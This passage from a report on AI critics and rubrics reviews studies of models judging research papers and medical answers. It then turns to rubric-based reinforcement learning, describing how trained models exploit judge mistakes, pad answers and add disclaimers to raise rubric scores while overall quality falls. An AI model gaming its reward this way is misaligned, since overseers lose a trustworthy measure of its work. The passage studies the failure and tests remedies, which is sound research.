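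The survey measured how useful people found the comments, not whether the criteria lead to the right verdict. The conference's own decisions can't be used to check this either, because the people making them could read the AI reviews first. Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues have evidence that the five criteria did not cause the weak judgement of significance. They had a model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, and compared their system with a single request for a review. The table shows how often each caught the planted error, as judged by another model.

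| Planted error | Single request | Stage for that criterion | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

The single request was also weakest on significance, so the separate stages didn't cause the weakness and may have reduced it. It is unclear how much the criteria themselves helped, because the full system also had tools, more computation and a chance to revise.

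The bottom row also shows that when the model combined its findings, it left out some errors it had caught. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

However, catching a planted error is not quite the same as judging significance, because a paper can contain no errors and still present an unimportant idea. Biswas and colleagues keep the exact instructions secret to make them harder to exploit, but their summary of the significance stage mentions novelty, competitiveness and missing comparisons with published work. These have more to do with whether a result is new than with whether it matters.

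### Economists and a model use the same form

Testing verdicts requires a critic that gives ratings. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations, has compared their ratings with those of language models. In the main comparison, *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro on 45 papers in economics and social science that experts had already evaluated.

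The model and the experts followed the same guidelines, rating each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, relative to other serious research in the area over the previous three years. One of the seven was an overall assessment, which they rated directly rather than calculating from the other six. The model had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any scores.

The table gives rank correlations, which show how similarly two sets of ratings order the papers. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

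| Criterion | Two reviewers | Model and reviewers' average | Model's ratings minus reviewers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

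The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because an average of several reviewers' ratings contains less random error than one reviewer's rating and is easier to match. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this in the overall ratings, which lowers the model's correlation from 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between two reviewers.

They conclude that GPT-5 Pro is comparable to an additional expert rater. That is reasonable, but 45 papers are too few to establish it firmly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.70 for the model's uncorrected figure, and from 0.13 to 0.66 for the reviewers'.

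The model does less well on Pearson correlation, which reflects how far apart the ratings are as well as their order. This correlation is 0.57 between reviewers but only 0.34 between the model and the reviewers' average. The model tended to give middling ratings to papers that the reviewers rated very high or very low, so an editor who mainly wants to find terrible papers has reason to be cautious about using it.

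The model's overall ratings were also 6.4 points higher than the reviewers' on average. If a pass mark of 75 suited the reviewers' ratings, it would probably let too many papers through when applied to the model's. The editor can fix this by raising the pass mark, which doesn't change the order of the papers.

A model could in principle agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, although Klotzbücher and colleagues treat the reviewers' agreement as a ceiling. Suppose each reviewer's rating is a view that all the reviewers share plus his own random error. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.43, a model that returned exactly the shared view would correlate with each reviewer at √0.43, or about 0.66. A model that agrees with reviewers only as much as they agree with each other may therefore still be making many mistakes.

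In the row for open science, the reviewers' ratings had no relation to each other, and the model was much harsher than they were. This is surprising, because whether a paper shares its data and code sounds easy to check. Perhaps the reviewers differed on how much sharing to expect from a working paper. A yes/no criterion such as "the paper links to its data" would avoid that question, but it would not cover whether the data are useful.

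The results also may not carry over to ordinary submissions, because The Unjournal had selected papers it considered important. GPT-5 Pro may have encountered the papers, or discussions of them, during training. The test procedure would have collected reviewers' overall judgement first, but these reviewers gave their overall rating on the same form as the seven criteria, which may have influenced it.

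### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

A critic that rejects bad papers might reject every paper. Kirgis and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested whether AI agents could do original research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

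Both authors clearly rejected the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified experiments, a lack of original contribution and prose that was very hard to follow. One said the agent had tried a few signals without success and jumped to the conclusion that no useful signal existed.

The agents also had an AI critic, which saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review template. In about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the authors gave. It found many of the same faults as the authors. For example, it noticed that the agent had chosen the "friendliest possible case" to study, which one author also criticised. But the critic listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave serious and minor faults similar weight.

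Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the critic was recognising poor quality or would have rejected any paper. In the table of 100 papers, a rubric that rejects everything agrees with all 70 of the reviewers' rejections. A developer has to include good papers in the test to find out whether a critic's rejections depend on quality.

Two papers are too few to show how accurate the critic is in general. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both could have made them harsher, although the faults they describe sound serious enough to justify rejection.

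### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

People still often cite an older study to argue against using judge models for specialist work. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered each one. Ten dietitians then chose the better answers on diet, ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers on mental health, and GPT-4 made its own choices on both.

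| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with members of the public | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 predicted the experts' choices only a little better than guessing would. It agreed much more with laypeople. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers trained it mostly on laypeople's preferences.

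The gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert is tiny. With 25 requests, 4 percentage points correspond to a single request.

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts objected to inaccurate or potentially harmful statements, such as one that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such statements. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while several experts preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client.

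GPT-4 had no rubric when it chose the better answer overall, so these results don't show that rubrics fail on specialist tasks. They do suggest some criteria a rubric should contain, such as "does not suggest a diagnosis from vague symptoms". The experts' rubrics in *RubricBench* raised judge models' accuracy by more than 20 points, and similar rubrics might have helped here.

Newer results are better, though not for every task. GPT-5 Pro's performance on The Unjournal's papers was much closer to the level of agreement between experts. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found that several models could distinguish expert-recommended articles from others with high accuracy, especially after training on examples. The models did much worse at separating several levels of quality or reproducing experts' reasons and comments.

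Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, report that the average of several ChatGPT scores for an article matches human judgement better than a single score does.

### Which critics had criteria

These studies tested different things, and blaming rubrics for every failure would be a mistake.

| Critic | Criteria it received | Verdict it returned |
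|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues' system | Instructions for five criteria | None |
| Klotzbücher and colleagues' GPT-5 Pro | The experts' guidelines for seven criteria | Ratings, including an overall rating |
| Kirgis and colleagues' critic | A NeurIPS review template | A place on a scale from reject to accept |
| Szymanski and colleagues' GPT-4 | None for the overall choice | The better answer |

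None of the four studies calculated an overall verdict from criterion scores, so they are evidence about whether models can find faults and make overall judgements, with or without guidance. Other studies, such as Pan and colleagues' test with human ratings and the recalculated recommendations for IJCAI, show how a rule for combining scores affects verdicts.

GPT-5 Pro's tendency to give middling ratings looks like a weakness of the model, since experts who used the same guidelines spread their ratings more widely. For the critic that buried serious faults among minor ones, it is harder to tell whether the model or the rubric was responsible. The human reviewers could tell which faults were decisive, so the model evidently lacked some of their judgement, but a rubric that marked certain faults as grounds for rejection might have made up for that. AAAI's respondents complained of the same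 tendency in a system with different instructions, which suggests that it isn't limited to one template.

### Starting with faults an editor can check

The Alignment journal's organisers plan to use AI critics first for desk review, when an editor decides whether to send a paper to reviewers. They want the critic to look for significant problems that the editor can check herself. They think language models are still limited on high-level questions that require understanding a whole long document, but are good at finding smaller mistakes that an expert can verify quickly.

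The main advantage is that the editor can quickly dismiss a false alarm. If the critic claims that a table contradicts the text, she can compare the two within a minute. But to check a claim that the paper isn't important, she would have to read the paper and know the field, which is most of the work of reviewing it. Overall merit would also be hard to judge for a new journal in a field that draws on machine learning, philosophy and game theory and has few settled conventions about method.

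At first, the critic will give information only to the editor. If it proves accurate, the journal may automatically return flagged papers to their authors with an explanation. The authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. The organisers acknowledge that this shifts work onto authors, and think it is justified only if the flagged problems are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility.

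Such a critic will still miss errors. An earlier version of Klotzbücher and colleagues' paper cites a 2025 study by Zhang and Abernethy in which even the strongest reasoning models found only a small fraction of the confirmed critical errors in manuscripts. Later models may find more, but an editor shouldn't treat a paper without flags as sound. Missed errors matter less in desk screening than in a final decision, because reviewers still read the papers that get through.

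Results from another AI conference, ICLR, give some support for starting with narrow tasks. In 2025 an AI system read more than 20,000 reviews there and privately pointed out vague comments, unprofessional language and questions that the paper had already answered. The Alignment journal's organisers report that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. People who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The reviewers could check each suggestion and ignore the bad ones, as the journal wants its editors to do.

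### If reviewers disagree, why match them?

Reviewers' overall judgement may be a poor test of a rubric. Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective. A rubric's verdict could therefore be right when it differs from the reviewers', and a rubric that matched one committee perfectly would often fail to match the next.

The objection is a good reason not to test a rubric against a single reviewer. If reviewers differ because of random errors, averaging more reviewers' ratings reduces the error. When two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.43, as in The Unjournal's data, the averages of two separate panels of four should correlate at (4 × 0.43) / (1 + 3 × 0.43) = 0.75. A rubric that disagrees with a panel's average is therefore more likely to be at fault than one that disagrees with a single reviewer.

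Averaging doesn't solve the problem if the reviewers have different standards. If one cares mainly about originality and another about soundness, their average reflects a standard that neither holds. To detect this, the developer can check whether the reviewers differ in a consistent direction, for example whether one always gives lower marks to papers that repeat an earlier experiment. If so, someone with authority over the rubric, such as the journal's editor, has to decide which standard it should follow.

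It also helps to report results separately for works on which the reviewers agreed. Accepting a paper that three reviewers independently rejected is much stronger evidence of a flaw in the rubric than disagreeing with a two-to-one majority. The agreed cases are usually easier, though, so a rubric that does well on them may still judge borderline papers badly.

### When a later outcome can replace reviewers

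For some work, a developer can test a rubric against an observed outcome instead of reviewers' verdicts. She can run a program that the rubric predicts will fail, or another laboratory can repeat an experiment that it predicts won't replicate. This works if the outcome measures the quality that the rubric is supposed to judge and the developer can observe it for rejected works as well as accepted ones. The outcome also has to arrive soon enough to be useful, and the reviewers' verdict must not have helped to cause it.

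Citations seldom meet these conditions. Thelwall (2025) notes that citations can't help judge recent papers, reflect only one of three commonly recognised aspects of quality, and are of little use in parts of the humanities, arts and social sciences. Acceptance by a prominent conference also brings a paper more readers, so some of the citations that later seem to confirm the decision to accept it may result from that decision.

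A critic can also predict citations for the wrong reasons. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which language models compared manuscripts in pairs. Pairwise comparison identified highly cited papers better than rating each paper separately, but there was some evidence that it favoured papers from established institutions. Such papers may well be cited more whatever their quality, so a developer who tested a critic only against citations could mistake this bias for good judgement.

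The Unjournal plans to use publication as an outcome. Its experts and the models both predict how prestigious a journal will publish each paper, and anyone can later check which predictions were closer. Reinstein and colleagues caution that this doesn't measure a paper's true quality. A journal's decision is also reviewers' overall judgement, so the test replaces one group's opinion with another's, although the new group is independent of the rubric.

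An outcome can often test only part of a rubric. A successful replication, for example, is evidence that a finding is sound, but not that it is important. The developer can check the soundness criteria against replications and the rest against reviewers' judgement.

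## Training a model against a rubric

A rubric that matches reviewers well on existing answers can still be a poor target for training, because training changes the answers. Models trained on rubric scores usually improve at first, but if training continues, the scores often keep rising after the answers stop improving. Researchers have found several partial remedies, but none makes up for a quality that the rubric leaves out.

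### From rubric score to reward

Developers train models on rubric scores with reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, often 16.
2. A judge model applies the rubric to each answer, which gives each answer a single number, the rubric reward.
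3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers about the seasons, and they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Only differences within the group count, so a criterion that all four answers pass has no effect on this step.

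One wrong verdict therefore affects the other answers too. Suppose the second answer names the tilt but makes a false claim and doesn't explain how the tilt changes sunlight. If the judge wrongly credits the explanation, the answer's score rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and the average rises to 0.58. The third answer hasn't changed, but it is now below average, so the program makes similar answers less likely.

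### What rubric rewards gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen's answers. For comparison, they also trained models without rubrics, with the judge rating each answer from 1 to 10, either with or without seeing the reference answer.

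The best rubric version beat the simple rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain on a score of 35 would be about 2.5 points. The gains over rating with a reference answer were small. Letting the judge combine the criteria itself worked better than using a weighted sum.

The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller than the HealthBench result but more convincing, because GPQA-Diamond questions have right answers. HealthBench scores come from rubrics, and a model trained on rubrics may partly have learned to write the kind of answer that satisfies rubrics.

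In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

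Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' table, even their weakest rubric outperformed rating with a reference, but only by 0.3 points, though they call the difference significant. The model's rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model could read a reference answer before writing them. In *RubricBench*, the models had only the task, and their rubrics did much worse than the experts'.

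### Why omissions matter more in training

Suppose an answer has three qualities, and each adds value equal to the square root of the effort the writer puts into it. The writer has ten units of effort, and the rubric covers only the first two qualities.

| Effort on each quality | Rubric score | Total quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 3.73 | 5.46 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

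In the first row, the rubric score is √4 + √3 = 3.73, and the third quality adds another √3.

The omission hardly matters when a teacher uses this rubric to grade pupils who have never seen it. If the pupils all divide their effort among the three qualities in the same proportions, those who work harder do better on all three. The rubric then ranks the pupils correctly, even though it leaves out a third of what the teacher values.

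Training moves the model's effort from the third quality to the other two, because effort on the third earns no reward. The rubric score is highest when the three qualities get 5, 5 and 0 units of effort, but total quality then falls from 5.46 to 4.47. Taking the first two units from the third quality lowers total quality by 0.22, while taking the last one lowers it by 0.77 and raises the rubric score by only 0.23. A developer who stops training early therefore avoids most of the loss.

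Training can also make a model more capable, which is like giving the writer more effort to use. But if she has 15 units and puts 7.5 into each listed quality, total quality is 5.48, barely above the original 5.46.

Qualities don't always compete as they do in the illustration. A model that learns more medicine may become both more complete and more accurate. But a more complete answer is almost by definition longer, and experiments have found large losses in brevity.

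### Credit that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways rubric training fails. The training judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet. The rubric may also omit something important, in which case even a judge that applies it correctly will favour worse answers.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

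Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

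By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini, almost two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. They started near 39% on the medical prompts and rose by about 25 points.

Some of this rise might have happened without any new exploitation. Once a model has learned the criteria it can really satisfy, the judge's mistakes will account for more of any new credit, even if the judge makes them no more often than before. But HealthBench scores suggest that the answers did get worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

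The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers, its members' verdicts agreed with those of medical and science experts with a macro F1 of about 0.80, similar to the agreement reported among experts.

Judge models make mistakes on ordinary answers too, but training makes the answers that benefit from those mistakes more common. Mahmoud and colleagues had models classify more than 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, the answer only implied what the criterion required, and in 29%, it gave a related idea or mentioned the general topic. In this last group, a judge might credit "explains how the tilt changes sunlight" to a pupil who wrote that sunlight and the seasons are connected. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred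 in nearly the same proportions.

Using a stronger judge is therefore an obvious remedy, but it is expensive because the judge has to grade every answer at every step. A cheaper precaution is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when to stop that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As the model learns what the rubrics require, this likelihood rises towards the likelihood with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, the gap between the two stopped closing within 100 steps of the point at which the panel's scores peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to detect that peak.

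### Winning with the rubric and losing without it

A better training judge did not fix the other failure, in which the trained model wins when judged with the rubrics but loses without them. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

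The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

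These judges are also language models, and no person compared the answers. Their instructions gave them some criteria, listing the five qualities and calling for a long answer with several errors to score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. This could have biased them against the trained model's long answers. But many judge models favour long answers without such instructions, so that usual bias alone doesn't explain the result.

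The fall in factual correctness needs similar care, because the scale counted errors. An answer with one or two incorrect claims got 5, and one with three or four got 3, regardless of how many correct claims it made. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but not a larger share of them. The trained model may therefore have been about as reliable per sentence but written more sentences, though a patient who reads the whole answer would still see more errors.

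The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria for what an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on criteria for being correct or avoiding something. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing any more medicine.

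Results on HealthBench's questions fit this explanation. Its physicians' rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoiding faults. When the panel applied those rubrics to the trained model's answers, the two kinds of judging conflicted less often, and the overall rating without rubrics fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. However, HealthBench's questions also differ in other ways, and the model had trained on the other rubrics in both cases. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model with more criteria against faults, so they haven't shown that such criteria would prevent the decline.

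Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about pitfalls, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at writing such criteria. Another possibility is that HealthBench doesn't measure much of the harm those criteria would prevent, because most of its weight is on content.

A stronger judge reduced the damage. In one panel model's comparison, overall quality fell 2.26 points on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On science prompts, it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in the best of these four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

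### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The program scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary because this satisfies the criterion "well-organised". With dropout, the summary raises the score only when that criterion remains.

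They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to new questions, using the test sets' own rubrics. The table gives Sonnet's scores, with averages for steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
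| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The peak was only slightly higher with dropout (69.8), so a developer who can tell when to stop training would get most of the benefit without dropout.

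Nearly all these results come from single runs, which makes the smaller gains doubtful. The exception is the 4B medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2, as in the table, but the other averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The 7-point gain for the 8B model on science is harder to attribute to luck.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and ordinary dropout removes each independently with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one keeps rewarding the same trick. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons. The largest gain was again for the 4B medical model, but that was between the later runs of the two methods. In the earlier runs,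 ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

Neither version can help with a quality the rubric omits. In the effort illustration, a program that ignored one of the two listed qualities at random would never reward the third. The test also can't detect improvement in an omitted quality, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded with rubrics too.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before the model being trained exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect. A second model checks that the defect is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

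In one example, an answer gives Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

On nine sets of paired answers, a judge using the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, against 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy dropped to 71.7%, and on one set of difficult chat questions it was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics. Fixing imaginary faults can evidently make a rubric penalise good answers.

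Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 user requests. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods of writing rubrics, though often by a small margin. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers, the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% under the best competing method. The most capable model's rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% under the best competing method.

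The length adjustment makes padding an unlikely explanation for these gains, but Yang and colleagues call this only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They compared finished models and did not track whether rubric scores and quality diverged during training. The repairs also depend on models recognising defects. If neither the attacker nor the checker thinks of a fault, the rubric still allows it, and the model in training may find it over many thousands of answers.

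### Revising criteria during training

Fan and Yoon's *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from a fault they call vacuous credit, in which the judge credits a criterion even though the response lacks the required information or action. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

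They tested how common this is with 1,000 answers from training that had earned credit on a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything in each answer that satisfied the criterion and left the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. The first two figures are somewhat too high if GPT-5.5 missed some of the content it was supposed to delete, but the judges evidently often gave credit to answers with little or none of the required content.

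MetaRubric makes credit harder to earn. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether that content is supported. Only the lowest score counts. If a criterion asks for the correct sample size, an answer that states the wrong one gets a low score, even though it contains a sample size. Each answer also gets a general quality score based on relevance, coherence and concision, and the worst score halves the rubric reward. As an extra check, a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about important facts using only the trained model's answer.

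After each stage of training, the program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails. It also clarifies wording that the model's answers have shown to be vague, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts new wording only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on cases set aside for this purpose.

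Fan and Yoon report that MetaRubric beat ordinary training with a fixed rubric and judge by 6 to 20 percentage points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hardest part of HealthBench. The PubMedQA gain can't come from satisfying a rubric judge, but much of it may come from the multiple-choice questions used as part of the reward. These results compare the whole method with ordinary training, so they don't show how much the revised criteria contributed.

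The revisions also have to preserve the requirements of the initial rubric, so if that rubric never mentioned drug interactions, clearer wording won't add them. The general quality score may penalise padding, which Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rarely did, but it covers only three broad qualities. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a system that adds criteria during training, but only for differences that a model identifies between answers.

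Fan and Yoon also cite RLR³, a method that uses deterministic checks and restricts the input available for checking. Persuasive wording can't fool a program that counts citations or compares a number with the correct one, but many criteria that matter in reviewing can't be checked that way.

### Are other rewards any safer?

Models learn to game reward models as well as rubrics. Developers train reward models on people's choices to predict which answers people will prefer. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues showed that quality rises and then declines as a model trains against a reward model. The curves in *Rubric Dropout* have the same shape. Anyone who gives up rubrics because of reward hacking therefore needs evidence that the replacement is better.

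The available direct comparisons, including the HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond results, favour rubrics over single ratings. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on medical questions with four different judges. Rubrics gave better results with every judge, by 4.7 points with the smallest but by only 0.1 with another. A weak judge may benefit most because, without a rubric, it has to infer what a good medical answer contains.

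However, these comparisons measure how good the trained models were after 300 steps, not how far either reward had diverged from actual quality. In the later studies, some declines began only after 200 steps or more, so longer training might have changed the result. Mahmoud and colleagues compared rubric-trained models only with the same models before rubric training. Their results show that rubric training can make answers worse overall, but not that training on single ratings would have done less harm.

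Rubrics do make the harm easier to diagnose. Mahmoud and colleagues could see that safety disclaimers had increased far more than correct statements. With a single rating, they would have seen only that the score went up. To find out which reward is safer, a researcher could train two copies of a model, one on rubric scores and one on single ratings. People would then compare both with the original at several points during training, without knowing which answer came from which model.

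## Dividing the work between the rubric and overall judgement

A rubric is easy to inspect and apply, but overall judgement can account for merits and faults that nobody listed. Organisations that grade difficult work usually need both. They then have to decide which comes first and who makes the final decision when the two conflict. The best answer depends mainly on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

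### Which comes first

A judge model can check the listed criteria before a person reads the work and gives a verdict. This saves the most time when many works fail for simple reasons, such as missing data, because the reviewer can return those works without reading them in full.

However, the results may sway her. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written law answers, cites evidence that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. It helps to show her only the failed checks, with the relevant passages, and to withhold the total score until she has decided.

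She also has to be free to overrule a high score. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a judge model graded three AI-written answers to an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. Although the model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the answers 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three answers are too few to show how often this happens, but errors of this size are a good reason to have a person read anything that matters.

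The reviewer can instead give her verdict first and use the criteria to explain it. This suits a thesis or a final decision on a paper, because somebody has to read the work in full anyway. But she may adjust the criterion scores to fit her verdict, as Sadler's markers did. If the criterion scores come to 8 out of 10 and her verdict is 5, she should record both numbers and explain the gap.

One person's overall verdict is also unreliable. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 would mean no inconsistency, the reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. A written scheme can reduce the number of graders needed. In a German mock exam, the marks for a script spread over 5.25 points among graders who had no point scheme and 2.94 points in another group that had one.

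### A place for what nobody listed

An open item lets a grader reward a merit that the rubric doesn't list. Nagl suggests limiting it to, say, a tenth of the points and requiring a written reason for any points awarded. He argues against a larger pool that graders distribute by general impression, because neither a second grader nor a model could check those points.

With an open item in the rubric, the teacher could reward the pupil who asked how Earth's distance from the Sun could explain the seasons when Australia has summer at Christmas. He would write "tests the explanation against a counterexample" and give her up to 10 of the 100 points, without inflating her score on another item.

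The open item's ten points are too few for a fault that should change the verdict, such as the reading-app company having written the test. The critic should use the item to send such work to a second reader instead of deducting points. If the same reason keeps appearing, the rubric writer can make it a criterion and regrade the earlier works.

An open item takes little extra effort if a person is already reading the work, but it is much less useful if a judge model fills it in, unless somebody checks the reasons it gives.

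### Handing difficult cases to a person

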